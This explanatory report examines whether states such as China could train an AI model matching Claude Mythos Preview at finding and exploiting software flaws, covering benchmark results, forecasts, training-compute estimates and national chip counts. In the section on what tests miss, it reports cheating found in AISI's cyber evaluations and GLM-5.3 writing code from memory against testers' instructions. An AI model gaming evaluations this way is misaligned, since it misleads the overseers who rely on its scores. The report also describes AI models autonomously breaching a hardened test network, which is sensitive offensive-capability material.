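
### What happened to real software

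Epoch AI could not find a test of how well models spot flaws in source code that was still hard enough to separate the leading models, so its June review also looked at real software. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. In curl, which is heavily checked software, four of the five flaws Mythos Preview reported were false alarms. To measure exploit building, Epoch AI combined about 15 tests and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of three to 13 months.

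But spending on the search had also risen. Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, dealt with part of this problem in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) by looking at firms that could not get the model. The study used about 177,000 vulnerabilities made public between January 2024 and October 2026 to compare 13 large American firms in Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude.

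Before 2026, disclosures by the Glasswing firms and the Chinese firms followed roughly the same trend. After the launch, the Glasswing firms' disclosures more than doubled relative to the Chinese firms', an increase of about 36 per firm per month. The Glasswing firms disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws and took no longer than before to fix them. Mosk found no effect when using the same method with a false launch date one year earlier.

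The Chinese firms could use DeepSeek's and Z.ai's models but showed no comparable rise, which suggests the gap between the models made a difference outside the laboratory too. But the Glasswing firms also received free usage credits and a strong push to search their code, and the study can't fully separate the effects of these from the quality of the model. The study also counts only flaws that became public, so it would miss any that a Chinese firm reported to the ministry but never published. However, Mosk found no sign that Chinese disclosure practices changed around the launch.

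Mosk also measured how often attackers exploited the Glasswing firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Before the launch, the share was 1.4%. It then fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The number of exploited flaws did not change, so the extra disclosures did not lead to more attacks. The share probably fell mostly because the disclosures added many flaws that attackers had never used.

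Independent researchers, who had no access to Mythos Preview, shifted their work towards software from companies outside Glasswing. Those who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. Some products outside the programme therefore got more human attention, which partly makes up for their owners' lack of a leading model.

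### The leaders since April

AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that a model can complete four times out of five. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security. In November 2025 it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

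At this speed, a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. If task length doubles every 4.7 months, a model four to seven months behind can manage tasks only about a third to just over half as long as the leaders can. If it doubled every eight months, a model with the same lag could manage tasks 55 to 70% as long. Chinese developers could therefore fall further behind in what their models can do even if their lag in months stays constant or shrinks.

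In September OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had scored 57% in CAISI's run. The test can no longer be used to distinguish between the leading models. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI also tried a new version built from flaws discovered in the previous three months, and the model scored 39%. The newer flaws may be harder, but models may also have learned about the older ones from public discussion in their training data, which could have raised GLM-5.3's score as well.

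AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gave the clearest sign of how far the leading models had advanced. Zero Energy is a hardened network that imitates a company doing secret commercial research. Its office, management and research systems are separate, traffic between machines is encrypted or signed, and the network runs intrusion-detection software. The model starts without a password and has to gain administrator control of the research systems.

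AISI had spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026). Its median was 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, Help Net Security reports. Both models invented and tested new techniques, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

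OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so one generation of models made the difference between never and always succeeding. Measuring the lag in months doesn't show that difference. GLM-5.3 might be able to do some of the work on Zero Energy, or none of it.

Apart from the missing defenders and the setup error, the network was easier to attack than a real one in several ways. AISI had switched off one of Windows' protections for technical reasons, the machines lacked the newest updates, and the network was small and had no cloud services. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said that the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, but that many real company networks may be less secure than Zero Energy, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

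### Claims and forecasts

In June, Zhou Hongyi, the founder of 360, presented a tool called Tu Long Feng as China's answer to Mythos. He said it had already found 3,432 vulnerabilities. He put the best Chinese models 20 to 30% behind the best Western ones and said that 360 made up the difference with a scaffold and its own security knowledge. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* notes that nobody outside the company has tested the tool.

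The number of flaws means little unless it is clear how serious they are and how many are new. Zhou's estimate of 20 to 30% is also hard to interpret, because it could be right or badly wrong depending on the measure. GLM-5.2 scored 16% lower than Mythos Preview on a well-known programming test and 63% lower on ExploitBench. His idea that a scaffold can make up for a weaker model is more plausible. In Semgrep's test, the best Claude model scored 37% with Anthropic's standard coding tool, while Opus 4.8 scored 53% with Semgrep's own scaffold.

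Tang Jie, the Tsinghua University professor who founded Z.ai, predicted around the same time that China would have a Mythos-class model before the first quarter of 2027. If the standard is building exploits, Z.ai met it in August, well ahead of his date. If the standard includes finding zero-days or carrying out long attacks, the forecast is still open. Tang presumably knew what Z.ai was working on, so he was mainly hinting at his company's next product rather than forecasting China's progress.

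Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months. OpenAI was quicker than that, with its GPT-5.6 scoring higher than Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in the summer, SC Media reported. Counting GLM-5.3's developer, at least two other companies had reached or approached Mythos Preview's level at building exploits by August. That is fewer than the "many" Anthropic expected, but the 12-month period has not ended.

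In June David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said the United States led China by six to nine months. That is close to CAISI's figures for general ability but longer than its figures for hacking. Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs the security company Securin, said that abilities now at the frontier become open-weight "in a few weeks", but no published measurement shows a lag that short. AISI's experts, who had designed Zero Energy, wrongly expected it to last into 2027.

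AISI now thinks open-weight models might reach the Astra models' level in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If the four-to-seven-month lag held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6 Astra between January and April. But AISI warned in July that its figures could not show whether Chinese developers would repeat the spring's big jumps. GLM-5.3 came close to repeating one of them, and it is too early to say whether repeating the next will take longer.

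### What the tests miss

Most tests have no active defenders. On The Last Ones, nothing happens when a model triggers an alarm, but a spy service that wants to stay in a network for years tries hard to avoid alarms. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is one of the few tests with a separate score for avoiding detection. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, although the newer model was much better at finding and exploiting flaws (100% against 85%). GPT-6 Astra also failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets.

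Testers also put in less effort than a determined state would. AISI said it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly because it did not tune its setup to them. It has also found that models solve harder tasks when it raises the limit on computing power, which changes how fast the leading models seem to be improving. An intelligence agency could spend months on one model and, if the model is open-weight rather than rented, train it further on the agency's own collection of exploits.

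Some errors inflate models' scores. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. The Straits Times reported that Irregular caught GLM-5.3 reaching correct answers by writing out code from memory, which the testers had told it not to do. A model that has memorised the answer to an old flaw may still fail on a new one, so scores on public tests are a poor guide to performance on zero-days.

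No outside tester can examine a model that a government keeps secret. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have very good private models and that it was "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, replied in effect that China lacked the chips and data to build a rival to the leading models. Hamal's objection applies to a secret model trained from scratch, but it is much weaker against a private copy of GLM-5.3 with extra training, which would need far fewer chips and would never appear in a public ranking.

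## Estimates of the compute needed to train such a model

Hamal's claim that China lacks the chips to build a rival to the leading models depends on how many chips that takes. Outsiders don't know how much compute was used to train Claude Mythos Preview, but in December 2026 Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its recent models that was lower than many people had guessed.

### The rule of thumb

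The usual estimate for pretraining is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token it reads. Two are the multiplication and addition used to process the token, and about four go to working out how to adjust the parameter. This rule appears in a 2020 paper by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which *Scaling laws as governance clocks* summarises. OpenAI's GPT-3, from the same year, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP).

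GPT-3 used all its parameters for every token. Many newer models use only some of theirs for each token, and only those active parameters count in the formula. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token. Training it therefore took far less compute than if it had used all its parameters for every token.

Reinforcement learning adds to the total. Writing out an attempt takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, and learning from it takes about six more, for a total of eight. If a model wrote a third as many tokens in its attempts as it had read in pretraining, its training compute would rise by about 44%. Hacking tasks can require especially large amounts of compute, because a single attempt may run to millions of tokens. Chips also get less done per second when a model is writing, since the model has to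 finish each token before starting the next.

Developers don't publish how much compute they spend on reinforcement learning, but there is good evidence that this stage matters. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had the same loss, yet their scores on an index of general ability rose from 130 to 140.5, according to a Chinese account of the article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on the same index, against 149 for o3.

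In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from OpenAI's loss figures that nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining. A state that matched only the pretraining of a leading model would therefore have a much weaker model.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimated the models' training compute. He also said that some of the models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP had advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The 10^26 figure seems to include reinforcement learning. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026),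 a LessWrong post, reports that McCandlish confirmed this on social media.

Anthropic did not say which models it meant. It gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so it may not have counted that model as released. In a reply to backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows for Mythos having taken more than 10^26.

Draft announcements that leaked in March described Mythos as larger than Anthropic's Opus models and "very expensive for us to serve", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026). In the LessWrong post *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd noted that Mythos cost customers about five times as much as Opus, which suggested that it was about five times as large. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *My picture of the present in AI*, guessed that it had about 800 billion active parameters.

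Guesses like these can be far off. Nesov had assumed that the Opus 4 models had 650 billion active parameters and used 120 training tokens per parameter, or 78 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure he lowered the assumptions to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, or a quarter as much. Both estimates are consistent with Anthropic's prices for the models, because nobody outside the company knows how efficiently its chips run.

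Nesov guesses that Fable 5, which Anthropic put on general sale in June, took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Fable 5 and Mythos Preview have the same pretraining loss, so they may well have needed similar amounts of compute, which makes 3 × 10^26 a reasonable guess for Mythos Preview too. The lower figures of 10^26 and 10^25 are still worth working out, because Anthropic's newer methods apparently get more from each operation. If Nesov is right about Fable 5 and a state used the methods of early 2026, it would need three times the 10^26 figures below.

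Anthropic had a reason to publish a low number, since it wants lawmakers to apply their rules to smaller training runs. But McCandlish also said that publishing it would hurt the company somewhat competitively, and a vague upper limit is easier to believe than a precise figure. Kaplan went further and suggested that a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any one run.

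### Chips, hours and dollars

The Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, can in theory do nearly 10^15 operations a second in a number format that developers often use for training. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from each other, so about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second is a more realistic figure. A run of 10^26 FLOP then works out as follows:

1. Dividing 10^26 by 4 × 10^14 gives 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for one chip, or about 69 million chip-hours.
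2. There are 2,160 hours in 90 days, so finishing in that time takes about 32,000 chips.
3. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million.

A training run of 10^25 FLOP needs 6.9 million chip-hours, or 3,200 chips for 90 days, and costs about $14 million.

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model in December 2024 to check the assumed speed. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek reported that this stage took 2.66 million chip-hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The speed was therefore about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second per chip. At that speed, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take 81 million chip-hours. It would cost about $160 million at $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek also used to calculate its well-known total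 of $5.6 million. The estimate above is therefore slightly optimistic.

Chip rental prices then rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). An increase from $2 to $2.60 per chip-hour would bring the cost of the run to $180 million. A state that can't rent that many chips in one place would have to buy them. At $30,000 each, 32,000 H100s would cost almost $1 billion, not including a building, power and networking equipment. The state could reuse the chips after the run.

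These are modest sums for a government. North Korea, the poorest of the four states, probably stole $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Getting the chips is harder than paying for them, particularly for a country that Nvidia is not allowed to sell to.

A state with fewer chips could train for longer. With 5,000 H100s, the larger run would last about 19 months and the smaller one less than two months. In 19 months the leading developers would release several new models, while the state's engineers would be unable to change the design they had chosen at the start.

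### The falling requirement

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute, for example by choosing better training data or changing the model's design. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put 179 models on a single scale of ability, using 1,324 scores on 38 tests, and estimated that compute efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Earlier work, which covered only pretraining up to 2023, had found an improvement of about threefold a year.

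Both estimates are meant to describe how fast methods improve in general. A state that wants to match an existing model needs a slightly different number, the rate at which the minimum compute used to reach a given level of ability falls. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a LessWrong analysis from December 2025, measured this directly. For each level of ability, the author found the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them and fitted a trend line to them. The median trend was a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gave about 60-fold.

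The estimated fall in the compute needed to reach individual levels ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold, which suggests that the method is unreliable. A critic in the comments added that developers train newer models more specifically for the tests, so their scores overstate their ability. The author's best guess was about 20-fold, with a range from 2 to 200. The critic still agreed that threefold was too low an estimate for catching up, and expected the compute needed for one level to fall about 13-fold over the following year.

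The table applies these rates to the compute a state would need to train a model as good as Mythos Preview. The starting point, for April 2026, is 32,000 H100s running for 90 days, which is the requirement if training takes 10^26 FLOP.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | December 2026 | April 2027 | April 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| threefold | 15,000 chips | 11,000 chips | 3,600 chips |
| sixfold | 9,700 chips | 5,400 chips | 900 chips |
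| 20-fold | 4,400 chips | 1,600 chips | 80 chips |

If training Mythos Preview took only 10^25 operations, every number in the table would be a tenth as large. The figures for 2028 are the least certain, because they assume that the trend continues for two years and that it applies to hacking as much as to the mathematics and science questions that make up many of the tests. Training such a model on eighty chips by 2028 seems implausible.

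Even at the middle rate, a state with few chips would finish sooner if it waited. With 5,000 H100s, a run of 10^26 FLOP that began in April 2026 would end in November 2027. If the state waited a year and then used methods six times as efficient, the run would take about three months and end in July 2027. But the leaders would have advanced further by then, and waiting works only if the state can get the better methods.

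### Who gets the better methods

Anthropic doesn't share its methods. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the company's internal data in the autumn of 2026 and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason. METR thought much of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research, but warned that the effect might be limited to tasks that a computer can grade. Anthropic removed many details from the report before publication. McCandlish said some were commercially sensitive and others might help competitors go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

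An outsider may therefore miss the most recent gains. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than other developers. If so, even an experienced competitor might need well over 10^26 FLOP to match a model that Anthropic trained with 10^26.

Outsiders have some advantages that the first developer lacked. They know the goal is possible, and often know roughly how it was reached. They can read papers, hire people who have worked at leading companies, and use an existing model to write training data for their own. Some developers also publish a great deal. DeepSeek described V3's design and training in detail, so an Iranian or Russian engineer can study what was one of the most efficient ways to train a large model two years ago.

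The tests of Chinese models suggest that China's companies get most of the efficiency gains within months. Four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to it at building exploits. Z.ai may have found similar methods itself, copied them, or made up for worse methods with more compute. Only the last would mean that China lacked these gains, but Z.ai has much less compute than Anthropic. Russia, North Korea and Iran have no developer with a similar record, so they would probably depend on methods that others had published.

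People who follow AI policy disagreed about what Anthropic's disclosure meant for secret projects. One commenter on backslashN's post thought such projects would be easier than the designers of proposed international agreements had assumed, since a smaller training run is easier to hide. Nesov was less worried, and guessed that new methods in 2026 had made pretraining about three times as efficient. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a developer with all those methods would still need 10^26 FLOP to match it, which would take tens of thousands of H100s three months. A site like that is difficult to hide. OpenAI's data centres draw 1.9 gigawatts for the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s. At the same ratio, 32,000 H100s would draw about 36 megawatts, as much as a small town.

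### Experiments, failures and staff

The final training run is a small part of what the leading developers spend. OpenAI spent a reported $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and expected to spend $50 billion in 2026. A $140 million run would be less than 1% of the 2025 total. Anthropic had more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 30 times what the example run needs.

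Some of that capacity serves customers. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly $2 billion of it on running models and $5 billion on research and development. Most of the research and development spending went on experiments and unreleased models rather than the final training runs of released models.

Developers need the experiments because they can't predict which design or mix of data will work best. They train and compare many small models, then test the most promising ideas at larger scales before starting a large run. They also use chips to produce artificial training data and test reinforcement learning tasks. Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research for this reason, even though the size of a single run has become a weaker guide to a model's ability.

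AI models increasingly do some of the research too, and running them also takes chips. In August 2026 more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. A state project could use open-weight models for this, but each one it ran would leave fewer chips for training.

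A follower can skip many experiments because it already knows which ideas worked. If it uses four times as much compute on experiments as on a final run of 10^26 FLOP, the total cost is $700 million, equivalent to 32,000 chips running for 15 months. If experiments use only as much compute as the final run, the total is $280 million. The ratio for a state project is unknown, but it would probably be higher for a team that had never trained a large model. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure also excluded earlier research and experiments, as the company said at the time, but many people quoted it as the full cost of the model.

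Large training runs can also fail when chips break or the model suddenly starts to get worse, and engineers may then have to go back to an earlier saved version and repeat days of work. DeepSeek reported that it never had to do this with V3, but it had already trained several models. Engineers' pay would add to the cost, though a government can pay them less than an American company would and put more pressure on them.

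Chip controls could matter even if the final training run needs fewer chips than people thought. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 to 80% of recent AI progress to better algorithms, and lists compute for experiments among the sources of those improvements. A country with enough chips for one large run but few left for experiments would struggle to find its own improvements. It would have to copy them, and would fall behind whenever the leaders kept a method secret.

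### Running the finished model

A trained model still needs chips for as long as the state uses it. Using it to break into networks would cost comparatively little. AISI paid roughly $85 for one attempt with Claude at AISI's 32-step network attack, so a thousand attempts at that price would cost about $85,000.

Searching for zero-days would cost much more. If a state searched 10,000 programs that a rival country depends on, and each search cost as much as Anthropic's $20,000 search of OpenBSD, it would pay about $200 million, more than for the final training run in the example. At $2 an hour, that is 100 million chip-hours, or about 11,000 H100s running all year. The real cost would probably be lower, since customer prices include the provider's profit and most programs are smaller than an operating system. But software changes constantly, so the state would have to repeat at least part of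 the search every year.

Even Anthropic may have been short of chips to run Mythos Preview. R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* suggests that this shortage was probably one reason the company restricted the model to partners. The $100 million in credits Anthropic set aside for those partners would pay for about 5,000 searches on the scale of the OpenBSD search.

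Running costs are falling quickly. Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (2026) found that the price of a given level of performance in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the price of finding flaws fell at the same rate, the $200 million search would cost about $15 million after one year.

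## Counts of the chips each state can use

China has dozens of times as many AI chips as the 32,000 needed for the example training run. Public reports of AI chips in Russia add up to about a third of 32,000, and nobody has shown that Iran or North Korea has a cluster of any size. Several teams have estimated China's total, but even their best estimates could be wrong by a factor of two.

### How analysts count

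Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count is misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's top speed in low-precision arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. By April 2025, for example, China had bought almost 1.5 million H20s, slower chips that Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules. These equal only 224,000 H100s, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

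The conversion can also mislead. The H20 is much slower than an H100 at training a model, but it may be better at running a finished one because it has fast memory. Huawei's Ascend chips probably reach a smaller share of their rated speed than Nvidia's chips do, because Huawei's software is less mature.

Lawful sales are the easiest to count because the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD publish accounts. Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production from its supply of memory, since each chip needs a certain amount. Adding up the memory Huawei could get from Chinese makers, old stockpiles and smugglers, it estimated that the company would make 1.5 million chips in 2026, which matches a Wall Street Journal report of Huawei's plans.

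Smugglers don't publish accounts, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. The first starts with indictments and news reports, which describe diverted or missing chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s by the end of 2025. The researchers then guessed that between 10% and 80% of smuggling is reported. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The two methods gave 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents, and the combined estimate was 660,000.

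ChinaTalk's April article put China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis* reached the same number by estimating demand. It estimated that China's AI services and training needed about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that only 20% of all chips were working at any moment. The match may well be a coincidence, since a share of 10% would give a total of 5.6 million and a share of 30% would give 1.9 million.

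An official Chinese speech, which a reader of the first article pointed out, is a better check. It put China's AI computing power at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025 (an exaflop is 10^18 operations a second). If the speech used the 16-bit number format, as Chinese statistics usually do, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, compared with ChinaTalk's count of 1.8 million for chips inside China.

### China's four sources

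The largest uncertainty is how much capacity Chinese companies rent abroad. In April ChinaTalk estimated it at more than a third of China's compute. By November, using a new model, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put it at about a fifth, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Cloud companies don't publish the figure and may not track it (see the blog post *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*).

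| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD chips bought lawfully, to early 2026 | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | ChinaTalk |
| Smuggled chips, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Epoch AI |
| Huawei and other Chinese chips, to early 2026 | 900,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | ChinaTalk |
| Huawei's output in 2026 | 880,000 | not given | Epoch AI |
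| Capacity rented abroad, November 2026 | 1.2 million | not given | ChinaTalk |

These add up to about 4.1 million. The sum leaves out chips smuggled in during 2026 and those that Huawei's Chinese rivals made that year, but it includes some Huawei chips not yet installed. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the total at 4.6 million, including 1 million rented abroad, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. Anthropic alone had more than a million chips at the end of 2025.

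The official Chinese figure has also grown, reaching 2,592 exaflops in September 2026, or about 2.6 million H100s, according to Pogled.info's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ*. The Institute for Progress puts the total at about 3.6 million, excluding rented capacity. Smuggled chips might explain part of the difference, since their owners have reason not to report them.

China's lawful purchases have nearly stopped. Nvidia told investors in November that it was no longer shipping licensed products to China. Chinese companies have instead bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and workstation cards this year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, but these cards are mostly useful for simpler work.

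Chinese factories can't yet fill the gap. Tom's Hardware puts supply from Chinese chip designers at up to 3.5 million chips in 2026, including about a million made overseas, against demand of well over 5 million. Epoch AI puts Huawei's output, adjusted for chip speed, at less than 4% of Nvidia's. Feith (2026) gave the Senate Banking Committee a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, 1 to 2% of American production. Memory is the main bottleneck. Epoch AI thinks that if Huawei had only Chinese-made fast memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

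The Institute for Progress expected remotely rented chips to provide a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027, as Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for most such rentals. If officials enforce it, the forecast for 2027 will probably be too high.

Tencent may move up to half of its 2027 Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, and Alibaba and ByteDance are also shifting money, according to Freedom Bunker's *China’s Tech Giants Redirect 2027 Chip Budgets Home* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. But those suppliers cannot expand fast enough, so Chinese cloud companies will probably invest more slowly overall.

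### Horinger from above

Satellite images can give a separate estimate for a single site. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the site had about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre.

The researchers measured the cooling equipment on the roofs, which shows how much heat a building can remove and so roughly how much electricity its chips use. Blurred fan blades and parked cars helped them work out when each building started running. They then used Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. They estimated that there were about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones. To check this, they looked at the site's electrical substation and backup generators, according to the Spanish technology site Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*.

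Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the Horinger site at 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts, and projects 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. The site uses about twice as much electricity per H100-equivalent as OpenAI's data centres, but China has plenty of power to meet the extra demand.

Cooling equipment gives only an upper limit on the number of chips running in a building, since the building may be half empty or its chips idle. Epoch AI allowed for this by assuming that about 76% of the racks were in use, the rate reported for the area. Analysts might never notice a smaller government cluster inside an ordinary office building.

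### One run in China

The example run takes 32,000 H100s for 90 days. That many chips is 0.7% of the Institute for Progress's total for China and less than half of what Horinger alone has. At its rated speed, Horinger would finish the run in about five weeks. If Huawei's software made the chips half as effective as H100s, the run would take ten weeks. If Mythos Preview took three times the example run's compute, as Nesov's guess for Fable 5 suggests, Horinger would need three and a half months at its rated speed.

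Most of China's chips are running AI services, so it is fairer to compare the training run with the chips used for training. ChinaTalk's demand-side article estimated in April that Chinese developers had about 128,000 H100-equivalents for training and research. The run would take a quarter of these for three months, or three quarters if it needed three times the compute. Experiments on the scale discussed earlier could occupy a quarter of the chips for 15 months. At least one leading Chinese company would probably have to delay its next model.

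A state project would also need its chips in one place. A Chinese official quoted by Pogled.info says China has 52 AI computing centres with more than 10,000 chips each. But matching 32,000 H100s takes about 42,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, so most of these centres may be too small for the example run.

China's best developers still seem to prefer Nvidia for training. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had trained their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The companies could only have rented these or got them from smugglers.

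Training on Chinese chips may be possible. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027. If DeepSeek succeeds, that would greatly reduce doubt that a Chinese ministry could train a large model without American chips.

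### What a ministry could take

Private companies hold most of the compute behind China's leading models. Neither the Ministry of State Security nor the military's Cyberspace Force has a publicly known training cluster. Each would have to build one, rent capacity or take over someone else's.

The Chinese state could realistically seize only the chips inside China. A foreign company can end a lease, as Oracle did in early November when it cancelled Tencent's reported five-year deal for 100,000 chips after US officials raised concerns. A spy service would also take a large risk by developing exploits in a foreign company's data centre. Even so, China has more than 100 times as many chips within its borders as the example uses.

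Chinese law allows the state to requisition civilian property after it declares a national mobilisation, but a declaration would reveal the project. Paying a state-owned telecoms company for computing capacity would be simpler and quieter. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the think tank IAPS, concludes that nobody can realistically control who uses a chip once it has been sold to a Chinese company, so military users would benefit as well.

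There is good evidence that Beijing directs which chips companies buy. It restricted imports of the H20 after Washington had lifted its own ban in July 2025. Regulators also told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, according to a Reuters report cited in Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Officials were evidently willing to make companies use worse chips to serve a national goal.

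The evidence that Beijing directs what the laboratories train is much weaker. Reuters reported in July 2026 that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. That month ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* described scenarios in which a Chinese company builds a model as good as Mythos. In one, the state keeps the model for itself and persuades other laboratories to give up some of their compute. Four of the newsletter's staff put the chance of this at 10, 15, 20 and 45%.

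Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August for anyone to download, although it was close to Mythos Preview at building exploits. Either the Chinese government did not think the model should be kept secret, or it did not act in time. A ministry could still be training a private version, and 32,000 chips would be hard to spot among several million.

### Jensen Huang's claim

In April 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argued in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that China already had ample compute to train a model like Mythos. He said China made 60% of the world's "mainstream" chips, and suggested that it had so much energy that it could make up for slower chips by using four or ten times as many.

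Huang has a large commercial interest in the answer. Nvidia wants to sell China more chips, and doing so does little harm if China already has enough. According to Tom's Hardware, the company's annual filing describes it as "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that Nvidia's share of Chinese AI chip sales was 66% in 2024 and that Huang put it at zero in May 2026. Huang briefly lost his job in November over a scandal involving a suspected Chinese spy, but WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that he was back by the end of the month.

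ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* answered that mainstream chips mostly control things like car engines and washing machines. They can't train a language model, however many China makes. The newsletter put China's output of chips that matter for AI at about a million a year, many of which depended on parts stockpiled from Taiwan.

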